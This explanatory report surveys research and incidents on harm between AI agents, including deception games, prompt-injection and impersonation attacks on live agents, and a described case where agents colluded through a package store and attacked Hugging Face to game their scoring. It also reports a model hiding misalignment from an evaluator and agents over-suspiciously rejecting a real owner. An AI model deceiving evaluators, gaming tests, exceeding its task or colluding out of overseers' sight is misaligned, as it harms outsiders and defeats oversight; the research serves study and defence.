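*Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) tested how well four models could deceive another model. In one game, a restaurant consultant advises a tourist who wants authentic food. The consultant knows which of two restaurants is authentic, but earns a 20% commission for recommending the other one. Game theorists call messages like this "cheap talk", because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and isn't bound by them. A rational tourist who knew about the commission would ignore the advice, since the consultant gains by recommending the same restaurant whichever one is authentic.

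When told to deceive, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded almost every time, while GPT-4o did worse in some versions of the game. Without that instruction, the models varied a lot in how often they lied. When the tourist fully trusted the consultant and both could see their past dealings, three of the four models lied in most trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 85%. Even models that seldom lied succeeded at least 95% of the time when they did.

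In the other game, a model undergoing a safety evaluation could confess to the evaluator, another model, that it was misaligned, or try to hide it. All four models always tried to hide it, and all except Llama 3.3 70B succeeded every time. The prompt told the model that insecure code had corrupted it, and the scoring favoured successful deception, so the game is better evidence of models' ability to deceive than of their inclination to do so. If an owner intends harm, the agent's ability matters more than its inclination, because the owner can instruct it to deceive. The targets in both games were GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, which are now old and may have been unusually easy to fool.

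Anthropic tested whether newer models notice when another party is lying. A listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, in a world it could not see. It relied on reports from four scouts, which were simple scripts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decisions, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

The scouts' reports overlapped, so the listener could catch the liar. If one scout reports that a road is clear and two others report that it is blocked, a careful listener stops relying on the first. Accuracy fell as the liar lied more often, but much more for some models than for others. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models dropped to 62%. Newer models generally did better in all four scenarios that Anthropic tried.

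An agent that lies at a fixed rate is fairly easy to catch, because each lie gives the listener another chance to spot a contradiction. A clever swindler would deal honestly for months and lie once, when a lot of money was at stake. The test also gave the listener three honest sources for comparison, which an agent dealing with a single seller would not have.

### One bad member in a cooperative group

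A hostile agent can badly damage a group that shares a resource, even if the others all behave well. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GovSim, the simulation in which agents fish a lake. Groups of four agents, one of them uncooperative, played for up to 12 rounds. Depending on the version, the uncooperative agent took too much, lied about its plans, made threats, punished others, grabbed resources early to force the others to act, or hoarded resources out of fear that they would run out.

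A language model wrote several plans for the uncooperative agent in advance and scored each on how much the agent would gain, how hard the plan would be to detect, how persuasive its messages were and how well it fitted the intended behaviour. The researchers used the best plan and had a model revise it after every round.

| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Average gain per agent, all cooperative | Average gain per agent, one uncooperative |
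|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 12 | 6.0 | 120 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 5.2 | 120 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 3.5 | 58.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 2.0 | 51.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 62.3 | 20.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The two OpenAI models give the clearest evidence because their groups always preserved the resource when everyone cooperated. The other models' groups often ruined it even without a malicious agent, and Mistral 7B's groups did so in the first round with or without one.

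Agents destroyed the resource fastest through open greed and early grabbing. An agent that lied about its intentions took longer, though a group might also take longer to realise what it was doing. On a scale where a cooperative group scores 100, an uncooperative agent with a single unchecked plan reduced the group's score to about 51, and one that chose the best of several plans reduced it to 27.

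The uncooperative agent probably harmed itself too. With GPT-4.1 mini, the four agents together collected about 191 units on average. Their Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality (0 if all get the same), was 0.3, so one agent could have had at most about 55% of the total, or 105 units. It would have had 120 by cooperating. This rough calculation from averages suggests that a sensible selfish owner would not want such an agent, though a competitor who wanted the group to fail would. Real groups can often expel a member that takes too much, which would limit the damage if they noticed in time.

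### A staged attack on live agents

Shapira and colleagues tried a wider range of attacks on agents that had real tools. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory, a shared chat server and control of their own computers. The attackers were people, but a hostile agent could have sent the same messages.

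The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as nothing looked obviously harmful. One researcher complained about a lost email, claimed to be short of time and asked for a list of messages. The agent handed over details of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it.

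A researcher impersonated the agent's owner by changing her display name to the owner's. In a chat where the agent already distrusted her, it checked the account number and refused. In a new private chat, where it could not see the earlier conversation, it accepted the false name, then deleted its own memory files and gave her administrator access.

In the attack most relevant to dealings between agents, a researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a document of rules and consult it regularly, but kept the ability to edit it. He later added harmful instructions. The agent refused about half the time at first, but he reworded the instructions after each refusal until it complied. It then sent another agent manipulative emails intended to make that agent shut down, and removed people from the chat server. It also shared the document with a second agent without being asked. An attacker who controls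 one agent may therefore reach others through it, and they may trust it more than they would trust a stranger.

After the two weeks, a researcher posing as an owner told an agent that a named person was planning violence, and asked it to spread the warning. The agent emailed everyone on its contact list, and within minutes participants were asking what was going on.

Some attacks failed. One agent refused to publish a disguised message designed to make other agents leak information, and kept refusing through more than 14 variations of another trick. In another case, an agent noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and a second agent, and warned the second agent. The second agent promised to refuse such requests in future, but the researchers found no record of this in its memory files, so it may not have kept the promise.

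The study was designed to find weaknesses, so its mix of successes and failures is a poor guide to how often attacks succeed. The researchers also did not follow the security advice for OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran the agents, which is to prevent untrusted people from messaging an agent directly. Following it would have stopped many of these attacks, but an agent that can receive messages only from people its owner trusts can't do much business with other owners' agents.

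### Real attacks in 2026

The largest collection of real attempts at deception or exploitation comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. People set up the agents and write their personality files. They can also post through the agents' accounts, so a hostile post may come from an agent or directly from a person.

10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, used a language model to classify 228,684 Moltbook posts from 28 January to 13 February 2026. The model labelled 18.3% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. That figure is probably too high, because most of those posts were in the manipulative category, where human reviewers disagreed with the model most often. The model labelled 1.5% (3,378 posts) as explicitly malicious, and this figure is more reliable because a security expert also reviewed those posts. They included scams, attempts to steal passwords and instructions to install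 harmful software. At that rate, an agent that read 200 random posts a day would see about three explicitly malicious ones.

Attackers on Moltbook seem to rely on persuasion more than on technical tricks. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that social engineering made up 31.9% of attacks over nine days and prompt injection only 3.7%. Hostile posts got six times as much engagement as normal ones. These figures measure attempts and reactions, though, and some of the reactions were warnings. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that attracted agents with an emotional story while its other posts contained instructions to transfer cryptocurrency. Several agents identified the attack in the comments.

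According to SecurityWeek, the security firm Permiso found agents whose owners had told them to attack other agents, including by urging their targets to delete their own accounts. Malicious intent and attempts are well documented, but there is little evidence about whether the attacks worked. 10a Labs did not measure whether any agent obeyed a malicious post, and Zenity Labs had not verified that the attack it describes succeeded.

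#### An attacking agent on GitHub

A campaign on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, provides better evidence of damage. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes an account that attacked at least seven software projects between 21 February and 2 March 2026. The account called itself an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, but a person may have been directing it.

Some of the attacker's targets were other agents. It twice tried to give orders to an agent built on Claude that sorts bug reports for the software company Datadog. According to Hamsen and colleagues, who work at Datadog, the agent recognised both attempts and carried on with its job. The attacker also tampered with the instructions that another project's AI code reviewer reads. That reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused both times and warned the project's maintainers. It had no tools for changing files,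 so the damage would have been small even if it had obeyed.

The attacker did succeed against ordinary automated scripts, which contain no language model and run whatever a badly written rule lets through. At Datadog, it made only a harmless change because the company had restricted what its scripts could do. At Trivy, a widely used security scanner, the attacker stole a password-like token. Someone then used the token to take over the project's repository, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious file that could have harmed users. This is a confirmed case of serious harm to another owner, apparently by an agent, but the attacker's attempts to manipulate other agents failed.

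#### The theft from Grok's wallet

On 4 May 2026, an attacker used Grok, xAI's model, to trick another AI agent into sending cryptocurrency. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker posted a coded message on the social network X and asked Grok to decode it. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Grok's public reply contained an order for Bankrbot, a separate agent that handles cryptocurrency, to send tokens. Bankrbot treated the order as genuine and sent the tokens from a wallet assigned to Grok.

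Neither agent was malicious. Grok decoded a puzzle, and Bankrbot obeyed an account that had authority over the wallet. The danger came from connecting them, because Bankrbot treated Grok's otherwise harmless answer as a payment order. Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, says about 80% of the funds came back, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The case confirms that agents can be exploited through one another, but it doesn't establish that one owner's agent robbed another's, since the attacker may well have been a person working by hand.

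### What suspicion costs

Agents made more suspicious to protect them from deception will also reject true claims. Shapira and colleagues saw this when a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and to have lost control of his usual accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him. He then offered other proof of identity, and they rejected that too. Instead, they asked the supposedly stolen account to confirm that all was well, which a thief would readily have done. A real owner whose accounts had been stolen would have had no way to get his agents back.

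Anthropic measured a related problem in a test where no one was lying. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent each showed that the other was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than guessing, because the shared facts favoured the wrong answer. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic ran 400 discussions with each model, so chance can't explain a gap this large.

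Distrust is only part of the explanation. In similar experiments with people, group members often don't mention what only they know, or they drop it once the group seems to agree. But even if everyone shares what they know, the group will fail if the others give it too little weight.

Suppose all four agents know the same three facts in favour of candidate A, and each also knows a different fact in favour of candidate B. If the facts are equally important, B is better by four to three. Suppose also that each agent counts its own facts fully but gives facts it only hears from others a weight of t, between 0 (no trust) and 1 (full trust). Each agent then scores A at 3 and B at 1 + 3t, so it chooses correctly only if t is more than 2/3.

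In a second case, A really is better, because nobody knows anything good about B. One member is malicious and invents five facts in B's favour. The honest agents score A at 3 and B at 5t, so they choose correctly only if t is less than 0.6. No single level of trust leads them to the right choice in both cases.

Anthropic makes the same point about its two tests, and argues that trust must depend on the situation. Better judgement can help with both problems, since Mythos 5 did best on both. In the example, the agents could notice that the true facts about B came from several members and the false ones from only one. Giving more weight to claims from several independent sources would solve both cases.

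A malicious owner can defeat that rule by running several agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that one operator can cheaply run many agents, deny owning them and make it look as though many independent parties agree. 10a Labs found two Moltbook accounts, probably run by the same person, that published 7,179 posts in one day, including almost 5,000 in one minute. Those posts were crude and easy to spot, but five agents with different names and writing styles would be much harder to recognise as one owner's. An agent that can't tell who owns the others can't know how many of its sources are independent.

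## How the harm grows with scale, and how costly it could be

Even honest agents with different owners are less independent than they look, because many of them run on the same few models. If one agent makes an odd decision, thousands of others may make it too. Agents also act faster than people can respond, use the same limited resources and copy one another, and each of these can turn a small failure into a large one.

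### Overloaded shared resources

A few extra requests can do a lot of damage to a service that is nearly full. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where requests arrive at random, the average time from sending a request to getting an answer is

1 / (c − a) seconds,

where c is the number of requests the service can handle per second and a is the number that arrive. Suppose c is 100. If arrivals rise from 50 to 59 a second, the average time goes from 0.020 to 0.024 seconds, which nobody will notice. If they rise from 90 to 99, it goes from 0.1 seconds to a full second. Above 100, the queue keeps growing until the overload ends. An agent that gets no answer may also send its request again, which adds to the load. In the run with 2.4 million job requests and 117 accepted jobs, Anthropic's agents sent about 20,500 requests for every job that got through.

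Operators of small websites have struggled with overload since at least early 2025. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (2025), Drew DeVault, the founder of the code-hosting site SourceHut, describes how the site was overloaded by crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, in this case for language models. The crawlers ignored the file that lists which pages they should leave alone. Their requests came from tens of thousands of addresses. Each address sent at most one request in any period he measured, so he couldn't solve the problem by blocking the heaviest users. SourceHut went down briefly dozens of times a week. DeVault spent from 20% to 100% of his working week fighting the crawlers, and his countermeasures sometimes blocked real users.

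The crawlers' owners got free text, while SourceHut paid for the servers and DeVault's time. But a crawler is usually a much simpler program than an agent, and DeVault did not identify the owners. He believed they used scattered addresses to disguise the crawlers, which is plausible.

Seventeen months later, SourceHut (2026) wrote that crawlers were still causing outages. It also complained that projects written largely by AI used far more of its resources than other projects did, and were often abandoned by their programmers. From 10 September 2026, it banned new projects from including original material written with language models. SourceHut says its reasons were mainly political and ethical, so the ban is weak evidence of how bad the overload was. But the ban also shuts out programmers who use AI carefully and put no unusual load on the site.

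The overloaded resource can also be a person's attention. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that a job applicant gains by having an agent send a tailored letter to every employer. When many applicants do this, employers have so many applications to screen that it gets harder to find the right person. Tailored letters also stop being a sign that the applicant cares about the job once they take no effort to write.

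### Copies that choose alike

Extra agents do more harm when they act alike, and Anthropic found that copies of one model often do the same thing even when they have a huge range of options. In an early version of the test in which agents built a computer game, 18 of 30 agents gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When agents could build anything they thought impressive, more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, although they could have warned one another.

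In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards, even though they could talk to each other. Similarity ought to help in this game, because two copies that always choose alike can only both cooperate or both defect, and they do better by cooperating.

Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different developers. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

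Similarity between agents can make failures more harmful without making them more common. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a certain mistake on a given day. If the mistakes are independent, about ten agents make it each day, and a day with more than thirty mistakes would probably not happen in a century. If the agents are exact copies facing the same situation, none of them makes it on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 make it on the other day. The average is ten a day in both cases, but the second is worse if simultaneous mistakes do extra damage, for example because the people who fix them can handle only thirty a day.

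Copies are also poor at checking each other's work. If three independent reviewers each miss 5% of errors, all three miss only one error in 8,000, but three copies with the same blind spots may all miss one in 20. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, points out that this failure looks like success to a person watching, because every agent confidently agrees.

### Agents that copy one another

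Agents can also become more alike by watching one another. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent in a group started with one of two arbitrary options. One agent at a time then saw everyone's current choice and chose again. Nobody told the agents to agree or rewarded them for it, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. Most models still tended to pick the more popular option, and a small lead could grow until the whole group agreed.

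*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) gives the formula that De Marzo and colleagues found for these choices. If m is the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B, an agent picks A with probability

P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1].

Here tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. When m is small, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm, so if all the agents chose again at once, A's lead would be multiplied by about β. If β is 2, a majority of 55% grows on average to 60%, then 69%, 82% and 93%. If β is 0.5, it shrinks to 52.5% and then to about 51%. A chance lead can therefore decide the outcome when β is above 1, but fades when β is below 1.

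For some models, β falls below 1 once the group is large enough, and the group stops reaching agreement. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* puts this limit at about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B, while Öz puts it at about 30. The limit was roughly 80 for GPT-4o. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups.

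These models are old, and a choice between two meaningless options is weak evidence about choices that matter, because an agent with no reason to prefer either option loses nothing by going along with the majority.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of agents took part in a much more serious case. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages.

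Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

This incident harmed a company that had no part in the test, and it is evidence of how fast bad behaviour can spread between agents. However, all of these agents belonged to OpenAI, so it was not a conflict between agents with different owners.

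Wijk and colleagues counted 1,188 messages from 53 agents in the main board's first three hours. Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Most of the agents had already stopped running by then, and the investigators could not determine why.

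Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to sort the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted to find out how the scoring worked, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. The researchers did not check this analysis in detail, but the agents' written reasoning contains examples of both motives. One agent admitted that the attack was outside its task, but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

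Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest. This would count as cooperation in a public goods game, but here it made the group more dangerous to an outsider.

Much of the effort came from a shared mistake. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises without doing them. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject answers they got this way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have handed in the answers and got full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past the supposed check, and those attempts led to the attack on Hugging Face.

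It is hard to tell how much of the spread was imitation. Anderson points out that agents would probably not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' example may only have helped them justify what they were inclined to do. OpenAI had also switched off some monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), most of the agents ran on one internal model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. A more varied group might not have behaved so similarly.

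Peers could also hold an agent back. One agent considered using a hacked account to email the owner of some private data, asked the others for consent, and dropped the idea when one of them objected. Another refused to join the attack. But such cases were rare, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a person.

Agents with different owners would have less reason to help one another cheat. But they use many of the same websites and code libraries, and Anderson warns that something in a shared environment could make many of them misbehave at once. Anderson also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of bad behaviour from agent to agent is currently easy to limit.

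### The flash crash of 2010

*Opinion dynamics* (2025) gives flash crashes as an example of the harm that agents could do by starting to act alike. Financial markets had a crash of this kind long before anyone traded with language models.

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of the drop within half an hour. American regulators traced the crash largely to a program that was selling about $4.1 billion of futures, which are contracts to trade at a set price on a later date. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

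Each program followed a rule that made sense by itself, and prices could collapse without any of them malfunctioning. The regulators' account may be incomplete, since prosecutors later said that a trader who placed fake orders also contributed.

AI agents may be safer in one way than the program that sold the futures, which ignored price, because a language model might stop if a price made no sense. But a stock exchange's operator can halt trading and cancel absurd trades afterwards, and no single operator can stop all the agents that shop, book and send email for different owners.

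### The argument that the cost could be large

The claim that harm between agents will be very costly if nobody prevents it rests on five premises:

1. Owners' interests often conflict.
2. Agents that serve their owners at others' expense earn more, so people keep and copy them.
3. Much of the harm falls on outsiders, so owners have little reason to prevent it.
4. Agents tend to fail together, so the harm can be sudden and large.
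5. Once agents are in wide use, the problem is hard to repair.

Owners' interests clearly conflict, since buyers want low prices and sellers want high ones. But haggling over a price mostly moves money from one owner to another. The argument that the harm could be serious depends on conflicts in which everyone can end up worse off. Experiments can't show how common those conflicts are, because researchers choose which games the agents play.

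The evidence that selfish agents earn more is mixed. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, where the owners were also simulated, copying successful strategies ruined cooperation in large groups, but cooperative strategies had the advantage in two-player games.

The real-world evidence is strongest for harm to outsiders. SourceHut's outages and the attack on Hugging Face both hurt people who had no say in what the programs did. The cartels in business simulations suggest that customers could be harmed too.

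Experiments provide good evidence that copies of one model fail together, and the Hugging Face incident is a real case. It is less clear how far this applies to models from different developers. They learned from much of the same text, which is a reason to expect some similarity, but Affonso found they differ a great deal in how often they cooperate.

The claim that the harm would be hard to repair has the weakest support. Developers can update a model for all its users at once, so the similarity between agents that makes failures larger also makes repairs faster. Claude Opus 4.8 was more honest in business simulations than its predecessor, apparently because Anthropic had left out one kind of training. But owners can keep using models they have downloaded, and those who profit from a selfish agent have no reason to want an update. SourceHut had been fighting crawlers for at least 17 months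 when it wrote that they were still causing outages.

The total harm could be large even if some of the argument's premises are false. For example, crowded services could do a lot of harm through small daily delays, without any sudden collapse. But if the problem is easy to repair, the total harm stays limited even if every other premise is true, because people will fix the problem once it becomes serious. The harm could then be large only if a single failure did lasting damage before anyone could respond.

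### Putting a figure on the harm

Shahidi and colleagues describe gains and losses from AI agents, and say that the net effect on welfare remains "an empirical question". Experiments with games express losses as a share of what the group could have had. To turn such results into a yearly cost in money, one would need something like

cost = V × s × l,

where V is the value of everything agents handle in a year, s is the share of it that involves a social dilemma, and l is the fraction lost in those cases. Suppose agents handled $1 trillion of business a year and lost half the value wherever there was a dilemma. The cost would be $5 billion if dilemmas made up 1% of that business, and $100 billion if they made up 20%.

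These inputs are invented, and the real ones are very uncertain. In the games, l ranges from almost nothing to nearly everything, depending on the model, the group size and the instructions. The games give no information about s. V is still small for shopping, since agents make only a tiny share of purchases, but it could grow quickly. A full estimate would also have to subtract the harm people would have done one another without agents.

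The cost of sudden failures is even harder to estimate. The flash crash briefly wiped out close to $1 trillion of market value, but most of it came back the same afternoon. Some people sold at terrible prices, and others gained by buying from them, so the lasting loss to society was far smaller than $1 trillion. A crash that bankrupted a large bank before prices recovered could do much more lasting damage.

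### Catastrophe without a rogue AI

Some researchers think that competition between AI systems could end in human extinction. In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued that making each system obey its own user would not remove the risks that arise when many systems serve many people. In 2021, Critch illustrated the danger in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* with several stories in which humanity dies out, although no single person or AI system is the cause.

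In the main story, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't fall behind. Automated companies deal with one another faster and faster, until they form a network that needs nothing from companies outside it. They sell people cheap and plentiful goods, so nobody can show a court that they are doing harm. Governments lose track of what the companies do. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the network is too well defended and too important to daily life to shut down. The network gradually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

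Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate rather than be left behind. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure drives every version. Correcting or shutting down one company would not help much, since others would take over its role. Critch compares this to how a group walking to a restaurant keeps going if one member wanders off. He therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as give each system better goals.

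Critics reply that the systems in this story are simply misaligned. An AI manager that served its shareholders would not keep raising production while they ran out of water. It would warn the board and work to secure what people need. Companies already compete hard to produce, and most of what they make is still useful to someone. Keeping people alive would also take only a small share of a rich economy's resources, so a company that cared about this would not have to fall far behind.

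A defender of the story can answer that a faithful agent may not have time to ask its owner. Suppose every board would like to approve major decisions, but waiting for approval slows a company down. Each board gains by giving up its say, whatever the others do, but if every board does so, they all lose control. This is a social dilemma between boards, and Sourbut and colleagues' theorem shows that faithful agents can still leave all their owners worse off. Small errors might then add up. If each decision kept 99.99% of what the board cared about and the losses compounded, only about 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions.

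Losses don't have to compound, though, if someone corrects them along the way. The dilemma explains why boards might give up control, but not why they and their governments would fail to take it back as people began to die. In Critch's story, countries with strict rules fall behind those with loose ones, and stopping the companies would mean something like a civil war. The prediction of extinction depends on boards and governments failing to take back control. Games with a few dozen agents are little help in judging whether they would fail, because that depends more on the power of future governments than on how agents behave.

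### Agents that make bargaining cheap

Agents might also settle conflicts that people now leave unresolved. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and a neighbour could make a private deal that left both better off. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them usually takes more effort than the deal is worth. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could remove most of this effort. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

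One of his examples is a delivery truck whose agent can pay to use a residential street. Suppose the shortcut saves the truck $3, and its fumes do 10 cents of harm to each of 20 households, $2 in total. The truck can pay each household 12 cents and still come out 60 cents ahead. If one household has a child with asthma and would need $5 to accept the fumes, the total rises to $6.90 and the truck goes another way. Nobody would negotiate over such sums in person, but agents could do it in an instant. Agents that share an online service could make similar deals, with those in a hurry paying the others to wait.

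Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a research programme on the idea. Obadia (2026), who wrote the programme's thesis, envisions agents that cheaply negotiate for their owners and check on the other side.

Krier acknowledges several limits. Someone has to decide whether the truck starts with a right to pollute or the households with a right to clean air, and this affects who ends up richer. Poor people may sell their right to clean air cheaply because they need the cash. Courts still have to enforce the deals, and the state must forbid some dangerous acts, such as releasing an engineered disease, because no price would make them acceptable.

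Making bargaining easier also doesn't make people honest about what they want. Krier imagines a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood. Software would ask each owner for the lowest price they would accept, then use the answers to make one offer that pays everyone the same amount. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 12 and 20, and the developer would pay up to 90 in total. For all three to accept, each must be paid 20. But the owner whose minimum is 20 could claim to need 30, and would get it. If the developer's limit were only 80, the same claim would prevent a deal that was good for everyone. Krier proposes a fee that rises with the price a person names. This would discourage exaggeration, but Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof suggests that no voluntary scheme can fully remove the problem.

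Agents can also make congestion worse because their time costs so little. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to hold many negotiations at once and to continue them for longer than a person would. This helps an owner find a good deal, but every failed negotiation uses up the other side's resources. An agent that could contact a thousand landlords for free would have little reason to contact only the five its owner might rent from.

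Project Deal showed that agents can complete ordinary sales between willing people. Krier's cases are harder, because thousands of people may have a stake in one decision, and he presents them as a vision, not as test results. If agents could handle them, the gain might well outweigh many of the harms from selfish agents, since pollution, noise and traffic already do a great deal of damage.

### Whether aligned agents and existing law would be enough

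Another view is that good agents and existing law would prevent most of the harm. Krier describes three layers of control over an agent. The law sets the outer limits, so an agent may not help with fraud or attack a hospital's computers. The company that provides the agent can add its own rules. Within those limits, the agent serves its owner. Krier expects competition to favour providers whose agents are loyal and useful, and he thinks existing law, with some updates, covers most crimes agents could commit.

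Agents that reliably obeyed existing laws would avoid much of the deliberate harm without any new ones, because theft, sabotage and price-fixing are already illegal. Such agents would not have attacked Hugging Face. Many of the agents involved in that attack recognised that it was outside their task but joined it anyway.

Obeying the law does much less to prevent harm that is legal. An agent can send a hundred requests a minute, reserve every table in town or match a rival's high price without breaking any law. Competition between providers may not help either, because customers choose the agent that serves them best, and the people that agent harms are usually not customers of the same provider.

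An agent could also be aligned in a broader sense, by giving some weight to the interests of people other than its owner. How much weight it needs before it will help them depends on the situation. In the lookup game, an agent would help if it valued a stranger's dollar at just over one cent of its owner's money. In the four-player public goods game, where the others gain three times what the owner gives up, it would have to value a stranger's gain at more than a third of its owner's. With 64 players the figure is about 49%. Many owners would accept an agent that gives up a cent to save someone else a dollar, but far fewer would knowingly pay for one that values a stranger's money half as much as their own.

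## Rules, institutions and training that change how agents treat each other

In the public goods game, a player who contributes gives up 1 and gets k/n back, so free-riding earns 1 − k/n more, whatever the others do. Charging every free-rider a penalty larger than that makes contributing the selfish choice. With k = 2, the penalty must be above 0.5 for four players and above about 0.97 for sixty-four. If everyone contributes, nobody pays the penalty, so the threat alone can raise each player's payoff from 1 to 2.

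The players don't have to become any kinder for this to work, but someone has to know who contributed and be able to collect. If the enforcer catches only one free-rider in ten, the penalty must be ten times as large. In the group of 64 that is about 9.7, nearly five times what a player earns in a round when everyone cooperates, and many agents could not pay it. Mistakes weaken the penalty further. If the enforcer fines a share q of free-riders and wrongly fines a share e of contributors, a penalty f works only if

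f(q − e) > 1 − k/n.

Without an enforcer, the players could punish one another, but punishing also lowers the punisher's own payoff. Suppose that spending 1 takes 3 from a free-rider, and that one punishment of the right size makes the free-rider contribute from then on. In a group of four, the punisher spends about 0.17 and gets back 0.5 in every later round. In a group of 64, it spends 0.32 and gets back 0.03 a round, so it needs more than ten rounds to break even. The other players, 62 of them in the larger group, benefit without spending anything, so each player would rather leave the punishing to someone else.

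### How well language models use cooperation mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms that can give selfish agents a reason to cooperate. It tested them in the prisoner's dilemma, the Traveller's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran nearly every match-up three times, which produced over 50,000 decisions.

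In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The mechanisms change this game as follows.

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's record. A second version adds the records of that partner's earlier partners.
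- **Mediation:** A player can let a mediator choose its move by a published rule. A good rule is to cooperate if both players delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating then earns 2 and refusing earns at most 1. If the other player doesn't, delegating is no worse than defecting.
- **Contracts:** Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a lone defector has to pay the other player 2, it ends up with 1 instead of 3, so it does better by cooperating.

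The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which one to use. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium under each of these mechanisms, provided games with several rounds are likely enough to continue. But universal defection is still an equilibrium, so we can't tell from the theory which outcome to expect from real models.

A score of 0 means players earned as much as if everyone had defected, and 1 means they earned as much as if everyone had cooperated. The last column gives the score after a simulation in which users kept switching to the models that earned more.

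| Mechanism | Average score | Score after copying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
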